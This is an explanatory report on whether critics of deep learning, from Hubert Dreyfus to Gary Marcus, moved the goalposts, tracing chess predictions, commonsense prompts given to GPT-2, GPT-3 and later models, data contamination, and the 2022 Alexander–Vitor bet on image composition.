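# Have critics of deep learning moved the goalposts? The tests, predictions and bets on record

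## What the accusation means and where it came from

Critics of deep learning, the method behind today's language and image models, have often named things that AI systems cannot do, and later systems have done many of them. Supporters then tend to accuse the critics of moving the goalposts, which means changing the criterion for success after it has been met, without admitting that it was met. The critics usually reply that they never made the claims now attributed to them. The dispute is older than deep learning, and an early example concerned a game of chess.

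In December 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, compared research on artificial intelligence to alchemy. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) remarked that no chess program could "play even amateur chess". In 1967 he lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT. The newsletter SIGART reprinted the game with that quotation as the only comment. The MIT researcher who had arranged the match described Dreyfus's reaction in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). According to Papert, Dreyfus protested that he had been misquoted, since he had stated a fact about existing programs and predicted nothing. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus had also written that digital computers cannot behave intelligently, and asked whether, if one did so tomorrow, Dreyfus would say that this had been true when he wrote it.

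Both men had a point. Deciding how much of one takes some definitions, and then a look at what Dreyfus wrote.

### The terms and the critics

Deep learning means training large artificial neural networks on data. A network has input units that stand for things like pixels or words, output units that give the answer, and many layers of units in between. During training, an algorithm adjusts the connections between units until a given input tends to produce the right output. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a deep learning system that has learned to predict text. Scaling means making a model more capable by increasing its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Much of the argument is about whether scaling can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. People disagree about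 what AGI means, so a bet on it needs to specify what would count.

In this report, a critic is someone who argues that deep learning alone lacks something essential to intelligence. An optimist is someone who expects current methods to keep producing large gains, whether or not they welcome those gains.

The best-known critic is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. His paper *Deep Learning*, written at the close of 2017, listed ten weaknesses of the method and concluded that researchers must supplement it with other techniques to reach AGI. He favours neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He thought even then that the field might be "approaching a wall", and he reused the image in the title of his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who often writes with Marcus, argues that AI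 systems lack common sense about the everyday world. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, argues that people mistake good performance on one task for general competence and underestimate how long a demonstration takes to become a working product. François Chollet, who wrote the Keras software library at Google, holds that intelligence is the ability to pick up new skills efficiently, so a high score on a well-practised task is weak evidence of it. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, sees intelligence as a collection of tools for particular problems and doubts that all-purpose intelligence is a coherent idea.

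None of this is a claim that machines cannot think. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley, himself a sceptic, put Chollet among scientists who doubt that more data and computing power will be enough to turn LLMs into AGI. Many of them, he added, are fairly hopeful about other routes. Marcus wrote in 2017 that deep learning was unlikely to disappear, "nor should it". An optimist who hears "deep learning alone will not get there" as "computers will never do this" will often think the critics have moved the goalposts.

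### What it takes to prove the charge

To show that a critic moved the goalposts, an accuser needs a dated statement in the critic's own words, with a condition definite enough that a later reader can tell whether a system met it. The accuser also needs evidence that a system met the condition exactly as worded, and that the same critic then refused to accept the result. If one philosopher says in 1970 that machines will never play good chess, and another says in 2020 that they will never write good novels, neither has moved the goalposts. Nor has a critic who says "I was wrong about that one, and here is a harder test", because that critic has admitted the mistake.

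Many statements are too vague to test. Marcus opened his paper with a remark Chollet made in December 2017, that deep learning had entered "diminishing returns territory" for most problems where it had brought transformative gains, such as vision and speech. Chollet gave no figure for how small the returns had become, so a reader cannot say which later result would contradict him. Marcus's own complaints are hard to test for a different reason. He began several with the words "deep learning thus far", saying, for example, that it is data hungry and shallow. Read literally, these complaints describe the systems of 2017, so no later system can refute them. But Marcus offered them as reasons to think the method would need help, which is a claim about the future. Dreyfus's defence had the same ambiguity between fact and forecast fifty years earlier.

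People also use "moving the goalposts" for three different things a critic might do. Suppose a critic has said that any machine that could play good chess would be intelligent, and then one is built. The critic might *replace the test* and ask for poetry instead. Or the critic might *raise the pass mark*, so that the machine has to beat the world champion and not just an amateur. Or the critic might *deny that the test ever supported the conclusion*, on the grounds that chess turns out not to need intelligence.

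A raised pass mark is the easiest of these to detect, provided that the critic wrote both marks down. Replacing a test can be sensible, for instance if the answers have leaked. Denying that the test supported the conclusion is an argument about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and the argument may well be correct. But it also applies to earlier failures on the test. If winning at chess is no evidence of intelligence, then losing was never much evidence that a machine lacked it, and the critic has to give up whatever support those losses seemed to provide, which critics do not always do.

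### What Dreyfus had predicted

SIGART quoted only part of the sentence it used against Dreyfus. The full sentence starts with "Still" and ends with a gibe that the world championship was only two years away. The gibe was aimed at Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The sentence closes a survey of the programs that existed in 1965, under the heading "Signs of stagnation". One of those programs had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In context, the sentence is plainly a report on the state of the art, and Dreyfus was right to object to the trimmed version. Even Papert conceded in a footnote that "no program can" is a pun, since it can mean either that no such program exists or that none could exist.

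Elsewhere in the same report, though, Dreyfus did make a forecast. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and said that significant developments in two of them "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. Chess and go were in one of those two areas.

Dreyfus reasoned that a chess program has to evaluate positions to choose a move, and that to do this it needs a definition of, say, "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on which pieces defend it, who is ahead, who is attacking, and whether capturing it would allow a forced mate. Some of those things depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player makes the notion only as precise as the moment requires, but Dreyfus thought a digital computer cannot leave anything vague. So either the programmer cuts the definition off at some arbitrary point, and the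 machine's play "will be crude", or the program follows every consequence, falls into a loop and cannot play. From difficulties of this kind he concluded that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion.

Dreyfus did predict that digital computers would make no significant progress at chess. He gave no date, and Papert complained that he gave no criterion for "significant" either. Papert argued that whether Dreyfus called Greenblatt's program significant or not, the answer would weaken his case. If he called it insignificant because it merely played respectable tournament chess, then the limit lay somewhere beyond ordinary human play, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluded. If he called it significant, then his method of inferring permanent limits from current failures had failed on his most detailed example, and there was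 little reason to trust it about translation or vision.

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) admitted that the program MacHack had beaten him at chess, and called himself "a rank amateur". A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought he made the admission "a trifle gracelessly". But Dreyfus added that MacHack had lost every game in its tournaments over the past two years, that it seemed to have reached saturation, and that computers were at best class C amateurs. He said this was just what one would expect, given the limits of digital machines.

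Dreyfus did not move the goalposts on his sentence about amateur chess, because it was not a forecast and he accepted the new facts when they changed. The better complaint is that he worded his actual forecast so loosely that the loss could not contradict it. His theory was as consistent with a program that played like a weak club member in 1972 as it had been with one that lost to children in 1965. The first result it could not accommodate came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, a digital computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games and showed that Dreyfus was wrong about chess.

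The optimists were hardly more careful. Simon had said that a computer *will* be chess champion within ten years. Papert, in words that Dreyfus quotes, later defended this as a reasonable statement of what researchers considered "a possible goal for the near future". With the ten years running out, Papert had recast the prediction as a goal, which cannot turn out false.

### Hofstadter changes his mind, twice

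Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, was not hostile to AI, and his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* drew many people into the field. In it he predicted that there would never be a chess program that could beat anyone. He guessed that a program that good would have general intelligence, and might announce that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. He labelled this a speculation, but it was much more definite than any prediction Dreyfus had made. It was also wrong, because Deep Blue could beat the best player alive without being able to hold a conversation.

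In February 1996, after Deep Blue won the opening game of its first match against Kasparov, The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter as saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." This is a clear case of denying that the test supported the conclusion, but Hofstadter also admitted that he had changed his mind, which critics are accused of not doing. He still believed that real thought in machines was far away.

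Davis's defence of the old guess is more debatable. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov had come back to win that 1996 match, called the prediction "thoroughly disproved" and yet, in a deeper sense, "profoundly right". Davis argued that Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it, and that this power of abstraction was Hofstadter's real subject. He added that the point would stand even if a later program overcame that power on the chessboard, as one did the following year. In his favour, he said so in advance, and his thesis was about adaptability in general. He noted, for example, that Deep Blue could not answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Still, it is somewhat lopsided to count Kasparov's win as support while ruling out beforehand that a loss could count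 against the thesis.

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that he had been wrong to tell his class a year earlier that computers would need many years to challenge the best humans. He also remarked on how many people were now rushing to assure the public that Deep Blue was not actually intelligent. Ten years later, the philosopher Daniel Dennett similarly observed in *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review, that many commentators had been tempted to insist that the machine's brute-force search was nothing like Kasparov's thinking. They may have been right about the search. Whether they had also changed their position depends on what each of them had said before the match, which can't be checked for a group identified only as "many commentators".

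Hofstadter's second change of mind became public in June 2023, when he told Amy Jo Kim in the podcast episode *Doug Hofstadter* that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. Now he listed supposedly unreachable goals that machines had reached, starting with Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov, then go, translation and answering hard questions in ordinary language. He was also astonished that depth could come out of a network in which signals travel in only one direction, and he said this showed he was naive. The pseudonymous writer Gwern noted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning & AI risk* (2023) that Hofstadter had recently been an energetic critic of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, though he had voiced such worries in private since at least 2014.

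In 1996, Hofstadter thought Deep Blue's success showed something about chess rather than about machines. By 2023, he saw it as an early sign of what machines could do. He had come to credit a success he once dismissed, which is the opposite of what critics are usually accused of doing.

### Tesler's remark

People who make the accusation often quote Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked at the research centre Xerox PARC. The usual version is "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler says in his *CV* that this is a misquotation, and that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", around 1970.

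The misquotation is about the name of a research field, and how a technique stops being called "AI" once it works and becomes ordinary software, whereas Tesler was talking about human vanity. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine can do must not be intelligence. He also applied this to animals, which would make no sense if the remark were about the field's name. But he wrote this correction from memory, long after the event. The earliest work he lists as citing the remark is *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where it appears fewer than eighty pages before the guess about chess.

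People have since applied the saying to language models, and its wording has changed again. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes a dinner with Aleks Jakulin, an entrepreneur who was impressed by the new LLMs but asserted that they were clearly not intelligent. This reminded the writer of the old line that "AI is whatever a machine can't do". That line may fairly describe a habit, but the story doesn't show that Jakulin moved the goalposts, because it doesn't mention him naming, before the models arrived, anything that would have changed his mind.

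## The questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong

Unlike Dreyfus, Marcus left a test that anyone could rerun. In January 2020 he published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, with a set of simple questions and the silly answers he got. Later models have answered them much better. Marcus maintains that this shows little. Whether he can fairly say so depends on what he originally concluded from the failures.

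GPT-2 was a language model from OpenAI that continued whatever text, or prompt, a user typed. Marcus used it to examine an old philosophical question. Empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, think that a mind learns almost everything from experience, while nativists, including Noam Chomsky and Marcus himself, think it starts with a good deal of structure, perhaps a grammar or a notion of physical objects. GPT-2 had very little built-in structure, and OpenAI had trained its 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 40 gigabytes of text. If it understood language, that would support the empiricist view.

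Marcus credited GPT-2 with writing fluent prose, staying on topic and coping with typos. But when he wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It gave 24 as the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each, and Creole as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Mykonos. Its answers also changed from one attempt to the next, and it scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before. He concluded that it "has no idea what it is talking about".

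OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. That August, Marcus and Davis (2020) published six of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review. They grouped the failures under biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. In one question, taken from a 1972 doctoral thesis, Penny tells Janet not to buy Jack a top because he already has one. The reader should infer that Jack would make Janet take the new top back, but GPT-3 wrote "He will get a top."

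Marcus and Davis thought that "a hundred times more input data" had helped "only a bit". By their own figures, the text had grown about elevenfold, from 40 to 450 gigabytes, while the number of parameters had grown a hundredfold. They wrote that more data made for more fluent language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence".

OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, which they put online, lists all 157 results: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They rightly called these counts "essentially meaningless", because they had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3, and had discarded the ones it handled well without recording them.

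Marcus and Davis also ran most prompts at two settings, which differ in how randomly GPT-3 chooses words. GPT-3 succeeded at the other setting on at least two of the six prompts that the magazine article listed as failures. When a dining table was too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 proposed sawing the door in half at one setting and taking the table apart at the other. They could fairly call that unreliable, but readers of the article had to follow a link to the full list to learn that GPT-3 had also given a sensible answer.

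### Alexander's rerun

In June 2022 Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, put fifteen of these prompts to the latest version of GPT-3. Nine were ones that GPT-2 had failed, and the other six came from MIT Technology Review. Four of them went like this:

| Prompt | Answer in 2020 | Newer GPT-3 in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies are on a table and the speaker adds another. What is the total? | GPT-2: "five trophies" | "three" | Right |
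| The speaker left some keys in a pub and went home. Where are the keys now? | GPT-2: "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere" | "in my purse" | Wrong |
| You have spilled a little grape juice into your cranberry juice. You have a cold, so you can't smell it, and you are thirsty. | GPT-3: You drink it. "You are now dead." | You take a sip to see whether the grape juice ruins the taste | Right |
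| A lawyer due in court has stained trousers and a clean, expensive bathing suit. | GPT-3: The lawyer wears the bathing suit, and a bailiff shows the way to the courtroom | The lawyer wears it, but this is not normally appropriate and an apology might help | Half |

Alexander counted five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts as right, depending on how strict one is, and scored the GPT-3 prompts at 4.5 out of 6. He said he had also checked similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's by hand, but he did not print those answers.

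Alexander thought the results fitted a cycle. A critic, usually Marcus, shows that a new model fails at trivial tasks and argues that these need true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critics find slightly harder tasks and say these are the ones that mere pattern-matchers "will never complete". Alexander added that Marcus might still be right about the larger question. He claimed that none of the printed failures were evidence about it, since each one went away within a year or two.

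Neither of the 2020 articles predicts that larger models will never answer the printed questions correctly, and the word "never" is Alexander's. His title, "AI Size Solves Flubs", also overstates his result, because the newer model differed in more than size. Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

Alexander also complained that Marcus had phrased some of the questions badly. Someone who says "my keys are now" probably means that the keys have moved. When Alexander asked outright where keys would be if a person left them on a table in a bar and went home, the model answered that they would be on the table in the bar. Marcus and Davis had anticipated this complaint in 2020. They had found a long-winded version of the grape juice question that GPT-3 answered correctly, and objected that nobody can know in advance which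 wording will work. Alexander was talking about whether the model has the knowledge, which a right answer under some wording suggests it does. Marcus was mostly talking about whether people can rely on the model, and they can't if they must already know the answer to find the right wording.

### Strings and kinds of error

Marcus replied the next day. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), granted that for any given question the chance of a right answer had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he said the real issue was whether the general phenomena would recur, and not whether the specific strings of words that he and Davis had tested would fail again. He saw "zero qualitative change" and denied that anyone could seriously claim GPT-3 had solved any of the six kinds of problem. "The overall goalposts have remained the same," he wrote, and located them in *Rebooting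 AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2. (In restating the six kinds he replaced "psychological" with "practical", which was Alexander's heading and not his own.)

Testing a model with new questions is reasonable once it has learned the answers to old ones. If a child gets 7 × 8 wrong and then learns that it is 56, a teacher who wants to know whether the child can multiply will try 6 × 9. In June 2022 new failures were easy to find. Davis told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned step by step and answered nine months. Davis (2022) posted more such answers in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* and described them as somewhat cherry-picked for failure, "but not very drastically".

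It is harder to say when a kind of error has gone away. Marcus offered to bet Alexander that, within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He allowed that they might need three paragraphs to make it fail, where one had been enough before. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty. Marcus gave no error rate below which he would call the problem solved. On his terms, a kind of error persists as long as two experts can find examples in a day, and I doubt that many people would pass that test.

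Gwern had disagreed two years earlier in *GPT-3*, calling the model "qualitatively different" from GPT-2 because it could pick up many tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt. That is a specific difference, but it doesn't settle whether the model understood anything about grape juice.

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran their whole list on the newer model. They had noticed that Alexander tested only questions that the older model had got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Since the answers are partly random, some failures would have turned into successes even if he had tried the *same* model again. On the full list, the share of successes rose only from 45% to 50%, and failures fell from 45% to 40%. Some answers had got worse. In one question, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 had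 correctly answered seven in 2020, but now it answered five.

This is a better test than Alexander's, but it isn't strong evidence either. In 2020 Marcus and Davis had "firmly" discouraged researchers from using the list to measure progress, and now they were doing so themselves. With 157 tests the first time and 80 the second, chance could easily produce a difference of five percentage points, or hide one of fifteen. They also marked strictly, failing an answer about eating soup without a spoon that they called fine except for a suggestion to ask for a fork. And they reported that the newer model was much less likely to give "risibly bizarre answers" and that its mistakes were subtler, a real improvement that a count of successes and failures largely misses.

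Davis and Marcus's results on the six questions from the magazine hardly differed from Alexander's. They counted three successes, one flawed answer and two failures, while he gave a score of 4.5 out of 6. On the question about the lawyer in the bathing suit, they received nearly the same text as he did. He gave it half marks, but they failed it, partly because their version added that a court might permit bathing suits in very hot weather.

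### What Marcus had concluded

Alexander then wrote a second essay, in which he argued that failures by small models say little about large ones. Suppose GPT-2 could answer 20% of all the reasoning problems one might set a human, and GPT-3 could answer 40%. Why couldn't some later model answer all of them? He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who did only slightly better than GPT-3, with 73% against 63%. Most people would not infer that the child lacked some essential component of intelligence. (Pinker, who took part in the same debate, doubted that each larger model would avoid the last one's blunders.)

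Alexander's essay originally said that, according to Marcus, GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus correctly objected that he had offered evidence, not proof. Alexander replied in *Open Thread 228* (2022) that he had used the word loosely, and he changed it.

The two also disagreed less than their tone suggested. Marcus put the chance that AGI would need a paradigm shift, meaning a fundamentally new approach, at 90%, and Alexander put it at 60%. They disagreed more about whether the new approach would involve the explicit symbols that Marcus favours. Marcus put the chance of that at 80% and Alexander at 34%. Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was simply a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

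Three years later, Alexander (2025) summed up the 2020 essay again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, a post mainly about a wager on image generators. He wrote that GPT-2 had failed to add 2+1, and that Marcus "declared that scaling had failed" and said it was time to "consider investing in different approaches".

Marcus had written that GPT-2 amounted to a huge test of Locke's hypothesis, and that "so far it has failed". He added, "Empiricism has been given every advantage in the world; thus far it hasn't worked." He ended by calling the model both a triumph for empiricism and "a clear sign" that it was time to consider other approaches. So the last part of Alexander's summary is an accurate quotation. "Declared that scaling had failed" is a loose paraphrase. It drops "so far" and "thus far", and turns a judgement on learning from data with little built-in structure into a verdict on making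 models bigger. The paraphrase does have some basis, because Marcus had stressed the "massive data sets and enormous compute" behind GPT-2 and was plainly advising against simply adding more.

Marcus's own sentence has held up worse than Alexander's paraphrase. Marcus wrote that empiricism had been given every advantage in the world, but a few months later OpenAI gave it a hundred times as many parameters. Because he wrote "so far", he was describing the present and did not make a failed prediction, much like Dreyfus when he wrote "no program can". But "so far" also weakens his advice, because if GPT-2 showed only that the method had not worked yet, it was a poor reason to stop before trying a larger model.

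### GPT-4, and how a published question gets easier

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported that the model answered all fifteen of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly after being told to keep its answers short. Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) mistakenly described the fifteen as a new list that Marcus had written for GPT-3, but nine of them came from earlier tests of GPT-2.

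Readers of the LessWrong post immediately suspected data contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers were in the training data. A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text, much of which comes from the web. If that text includes Marcus's question followed by a good answer, the model becomes more likely to produce that answer when given the question, whether or not it could have worked it out. A developer could also pay people to write hundreds of similar questions with correct answers and add them to the training data. Marcus raised both possibilities in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025). Outsiders can't check because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. Marcus complained in 2023 that this made it impossible to explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures.

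One LessWrong commenter objected that the web pages that carried Marcus's questions mostly gave the wrong answers. A model that had memorised those pages should write "You are now dead" about the grape juice. This is a good point, but it doesn't cover every case. Marcus and Davis's article had said to tip the table on its side or take its legs off, and the 2022 model gave one of those answers to Alexander and the other to Marcus and Davis. These are also the obvious answers, so the model may not have memorised them. Alexander's post then printed nine correct answers with ticks beside them, so any model trained on later web text could have learned them.

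A tester who wants to separate memory from ability needs questions that the model cannot have seen. One can keep the structure of an old question and change the details, for example by replacing clothes at the dry cleaner's with a coat at the tailor's, or by changing the number of frogs. If the model does well on the old questions and much worse on new ones that are equally hard, it has probably memorised the old ones. The tester also needs many questions of each kind, several attempts at each, and a reasonable proportion of questions that earlier models got right. The results would give an error rate for each kind of question, such as physical reasoning, which others could compare with the next model's.

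Nobody in this dispute ran such a test on GPT-4. A LessWrong commenter reworded a couple of the prompts and found that the model did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorisation. When Marcus raised contamination again in 2025, this time about image prompts, Alexander replied in *Open Thread 390* that the newer system also succeeded on other prompts of about the same difficulty. That is the right sort of evidence, but he pointed to only one example.

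But Marcus was right that GPT-4 would still make mistakes. It had trouble picking out the third letter of the third word in a sentence, which several commenters blamed on such models receiving text in chunks rather than letter by letter. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) called the improvement over the previous model "genuinely impressive", but devised 21 reasoning problems to test GPT-4 and ended up highly sceptical that it could reason. Marcus would probably have won his bet, but that would not have refuted Alexander's position.

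### Retests since 2025

The old prompts look easy for recent models, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 2020 Marcus prompted GPT-2 with the statements that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield. One of its outputs was that Peter "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". In July 2025 a reader of Alexander's blog reported that a current model inferred that Peter loves Susan and laid out the steps in formal logic. Marcus answered that well-known examples are not a great test of broad abilities, since developers can train on them. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists many of his later tests, on mathematics, verse and images, but no rerun of the 2020 questions after June 2022.

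Todd's post is more informative, because he used questions that were only a week old, too new to have been in the training data of the model he tested. In February 2025 Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of the US states with their populations, areas and incomes, and the free model, GPT-4o, left several states out. He had also asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Todd gave the request for a table to o1, a model that OpenAI had already released and had trained to reason at length before answering. It listed all fifty states and, when asked, correctly counted the vowels in their names. But o1 had been given a good deal more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than GPT-4o, so the result supports Alexander's expectation that failures go away quickly more than it supports the idea that size alone removes them.

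GPT-5, released in August 2025, still made errors that critics had been describing for years. Marcus reported in *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* that it struggled to follow the rules of chess and still had trouble with parts and wholes in generated images. Sherwood News' *GPT-5 a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything that sucks at spelling* described trouble with the word "blueberry" and with maps. More systematically, *Has GPT-5 achieved spatial intelligence?* found persistent failures at folding paper, assembling objects and counting partly hidden objects, but near-human results on some non-spatial tests.

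Some of these failures fall under the 2020 headings. Following a chess game requires keeping track of objects, and folding paper requires physical reasoning, although both are much harder than remembering where the dry cleaning is. Spelling was not one of the headings. The failures are also a poor guide to what models can do now. The *GPT-5* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ranked the model first of 136 when it came out and 71st of 242 by June 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that Chollet helped to design, GPT-5 scored 10%, and the best score had reached 96%.

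### Whether the goalposts moved

Marcus and Davis kept testing for common sense about everyday situations between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Marcus had already used the question about the dry cleaner's on GPT-2. However, they chose the new examples because GPT-3 failed them, and they do not report in their article how it did on the January questions as a whole. That evidence could not show how much had improved, so they had no real basis for saying "only a bit".

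Marcus had never written down a pass mark, so strictly speaking he did not raise one. But he did come to need less failure to make his case. In January 2020 he complained that GPT-2 failed questions about particular animals and objects "more often than not". By June 2022 it was enough that he and Davis could make the next model fail within a day. He can reply that his complaint was always about reliability, and the 2020 articles support this.

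This case best fits the kind of change in which a critic denies that the test supported the conclusion. Marcus has a partial defence here, because one absurd answer is enough to show that a system is unreliable, but one sensible answer isn't enough to show that it is reliable. The printed failures were good evidence that nobody should have trusted the GPT-3 of 2020 with medical advice, and that remains true however well later models perform.

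But Marcus and Davis had made a broader claim, that GPT-3 had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world, and much of their evidence was its answers to particular prompts. If wrong answers to a few questions could support such a broad conclusion, right answers to the same questions, and to new ones like them, must count against applying it to the models that gave them. In 2022 Marcus accepted that the answers had improved, but he still drew the same conclusion about the newer models.

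## The 2022 bet on whether AI could draw what it was told

Marcus and Alexander never agreed on a test that could settle their argument about text, but in the same month, June 2022, Alexander agreed with someone else on a test about pictures. He had been designing stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI system that turns written descriptions into images. When he asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, one of the results was a half-human, half-raven "abomination".

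DALL-E 2 was bad at compositionality, which means building or understanding a whole from its parts and their relations. It drew most of the things in a prompt, but often in the wrong arrangement. If the prompt described an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut, where lipstick is more plausible.

Alexander thought that a slightly better language model would fix most of this, and that such problems would go away "with a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor told him he was being naive and offered him a bet. Vitor thought the pictures showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and that "truly solving" the problem was AI-complete, meaning about as hard as building a machine with general intelligence.

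Alexander and Vitor agreed that on 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator available, which Alexander could choose, and have it make ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular" for at least three of the prompts. Otherwise Vitor would win. If they disagreed about the pictures, Gwern would judge.

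### Three years of marking

DALL-E 2 scored 0 out of 5 in June 2022. The table gives the later results for each scene. Alexander did some of the marking himself, and the outside raters worked for Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI systems.

| Scene | Imagen, Sept 2022 (Alexander) | Imagen, 2022 (outside raters) | DALL-E 3, Jan 2024 (outside raters) | Imagen 3, Dec 2024 (Alexander) | GPT-4o, June 2025 (Alexander and Gwern) |
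|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: woman in a library, raven on her shoulder, key in its mouth | No | No | 0 of 10 images | No | Yes |
| Oil painting: man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | 9 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Yes | Split 5–5 | 0 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: astronaut in space holding a fox in lipstick | No | No | 0 of 10 | No | Yes |
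| Pixel art: farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball | Yes | No | 2 of 10 | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **3** | **1** | **2** | **3** | **5** |

Alexander gave the September 2022 score in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he replaced them with robots. His third success was a robot in "a little hat", which he accepted as an attempt at a farmer because asking for a robot had complicated the prompt. In the same post, he refused DALL-E 2 the point for this scene because its farmer was standing in front of the cathedral and not inside it, and wrote that he was choosing to be unkind. If he had marked Imagen as strictly, it would have scored two points at most.

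Surge AI then asked ten people to judge each of Imagen's pictures. Nine accepted the best cat. They split evenly over a llama with something like a globe on its rump, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. In a direct comparison, raters preferred Imagen's pictures on three prompts and DALL-E 2's on the other two, so the improvement Alexander was celebrating may have been small. On 8 October Alexander retracted his claim on the page where he lists his mistakes.

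For the January 2024 round, Surge AI tested two newer systems. Midjourney failed with all fifty of its images, and DALL-E 3 succeeded on two prompts. Two of DALL-E 3's astronaut images came close, so the company asked people who had not seen the prompt to describe them. In one, they saw a fox in red lipstick, but it was floating in front of the astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but one viewer saw a cherry in its mouth and another saw its tongue. Surge AI failed both images, which infuriated some people on prediction markets, where traders had put the chance of a win by the end of 2023 at 62%.

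Imagen 3 probably reached the required score in late 2024. Alexander gave it three out of five, and *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a post on LessWrong, gave it four using only four images per prompt. But the terms called for a test on one particular day, and Alexander could not reach Surge AI's Edwin Chen for an outside opinion, so he waited.

On 1 June 2025 GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try. Some readers complained that the stained glass looked more like a drawing and that the ball was orange. Gwern was willing to call the ball red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander would still have won the bet if he had conceded both points.

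*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* wrongly describes GPT-4o as "released in May 2025". OpenAI released it in May 2024, and Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, mentions using it in November 2024. Alexander's pictures came from a new image generator that OpenAI added to the model in March 2025. Both the model and the image generator were out before the bet's deadline.

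### The accusation against Alexander

Vitor conceded the bet in July 2025 but complained about how Alexander had treated him. In 2022 he had woken up to find hundreds of comments discussing the bet as if it were over, though nobody had asked him whether he accepted the pictures. He also said he had never agreed to the robots. Alexander's victory post says "we agreed" on them, but the written terms don't mention robots. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted he had changed the terms slightly and had claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed it again, all without consulting Vitor. He called this bad behaviour and apologised.

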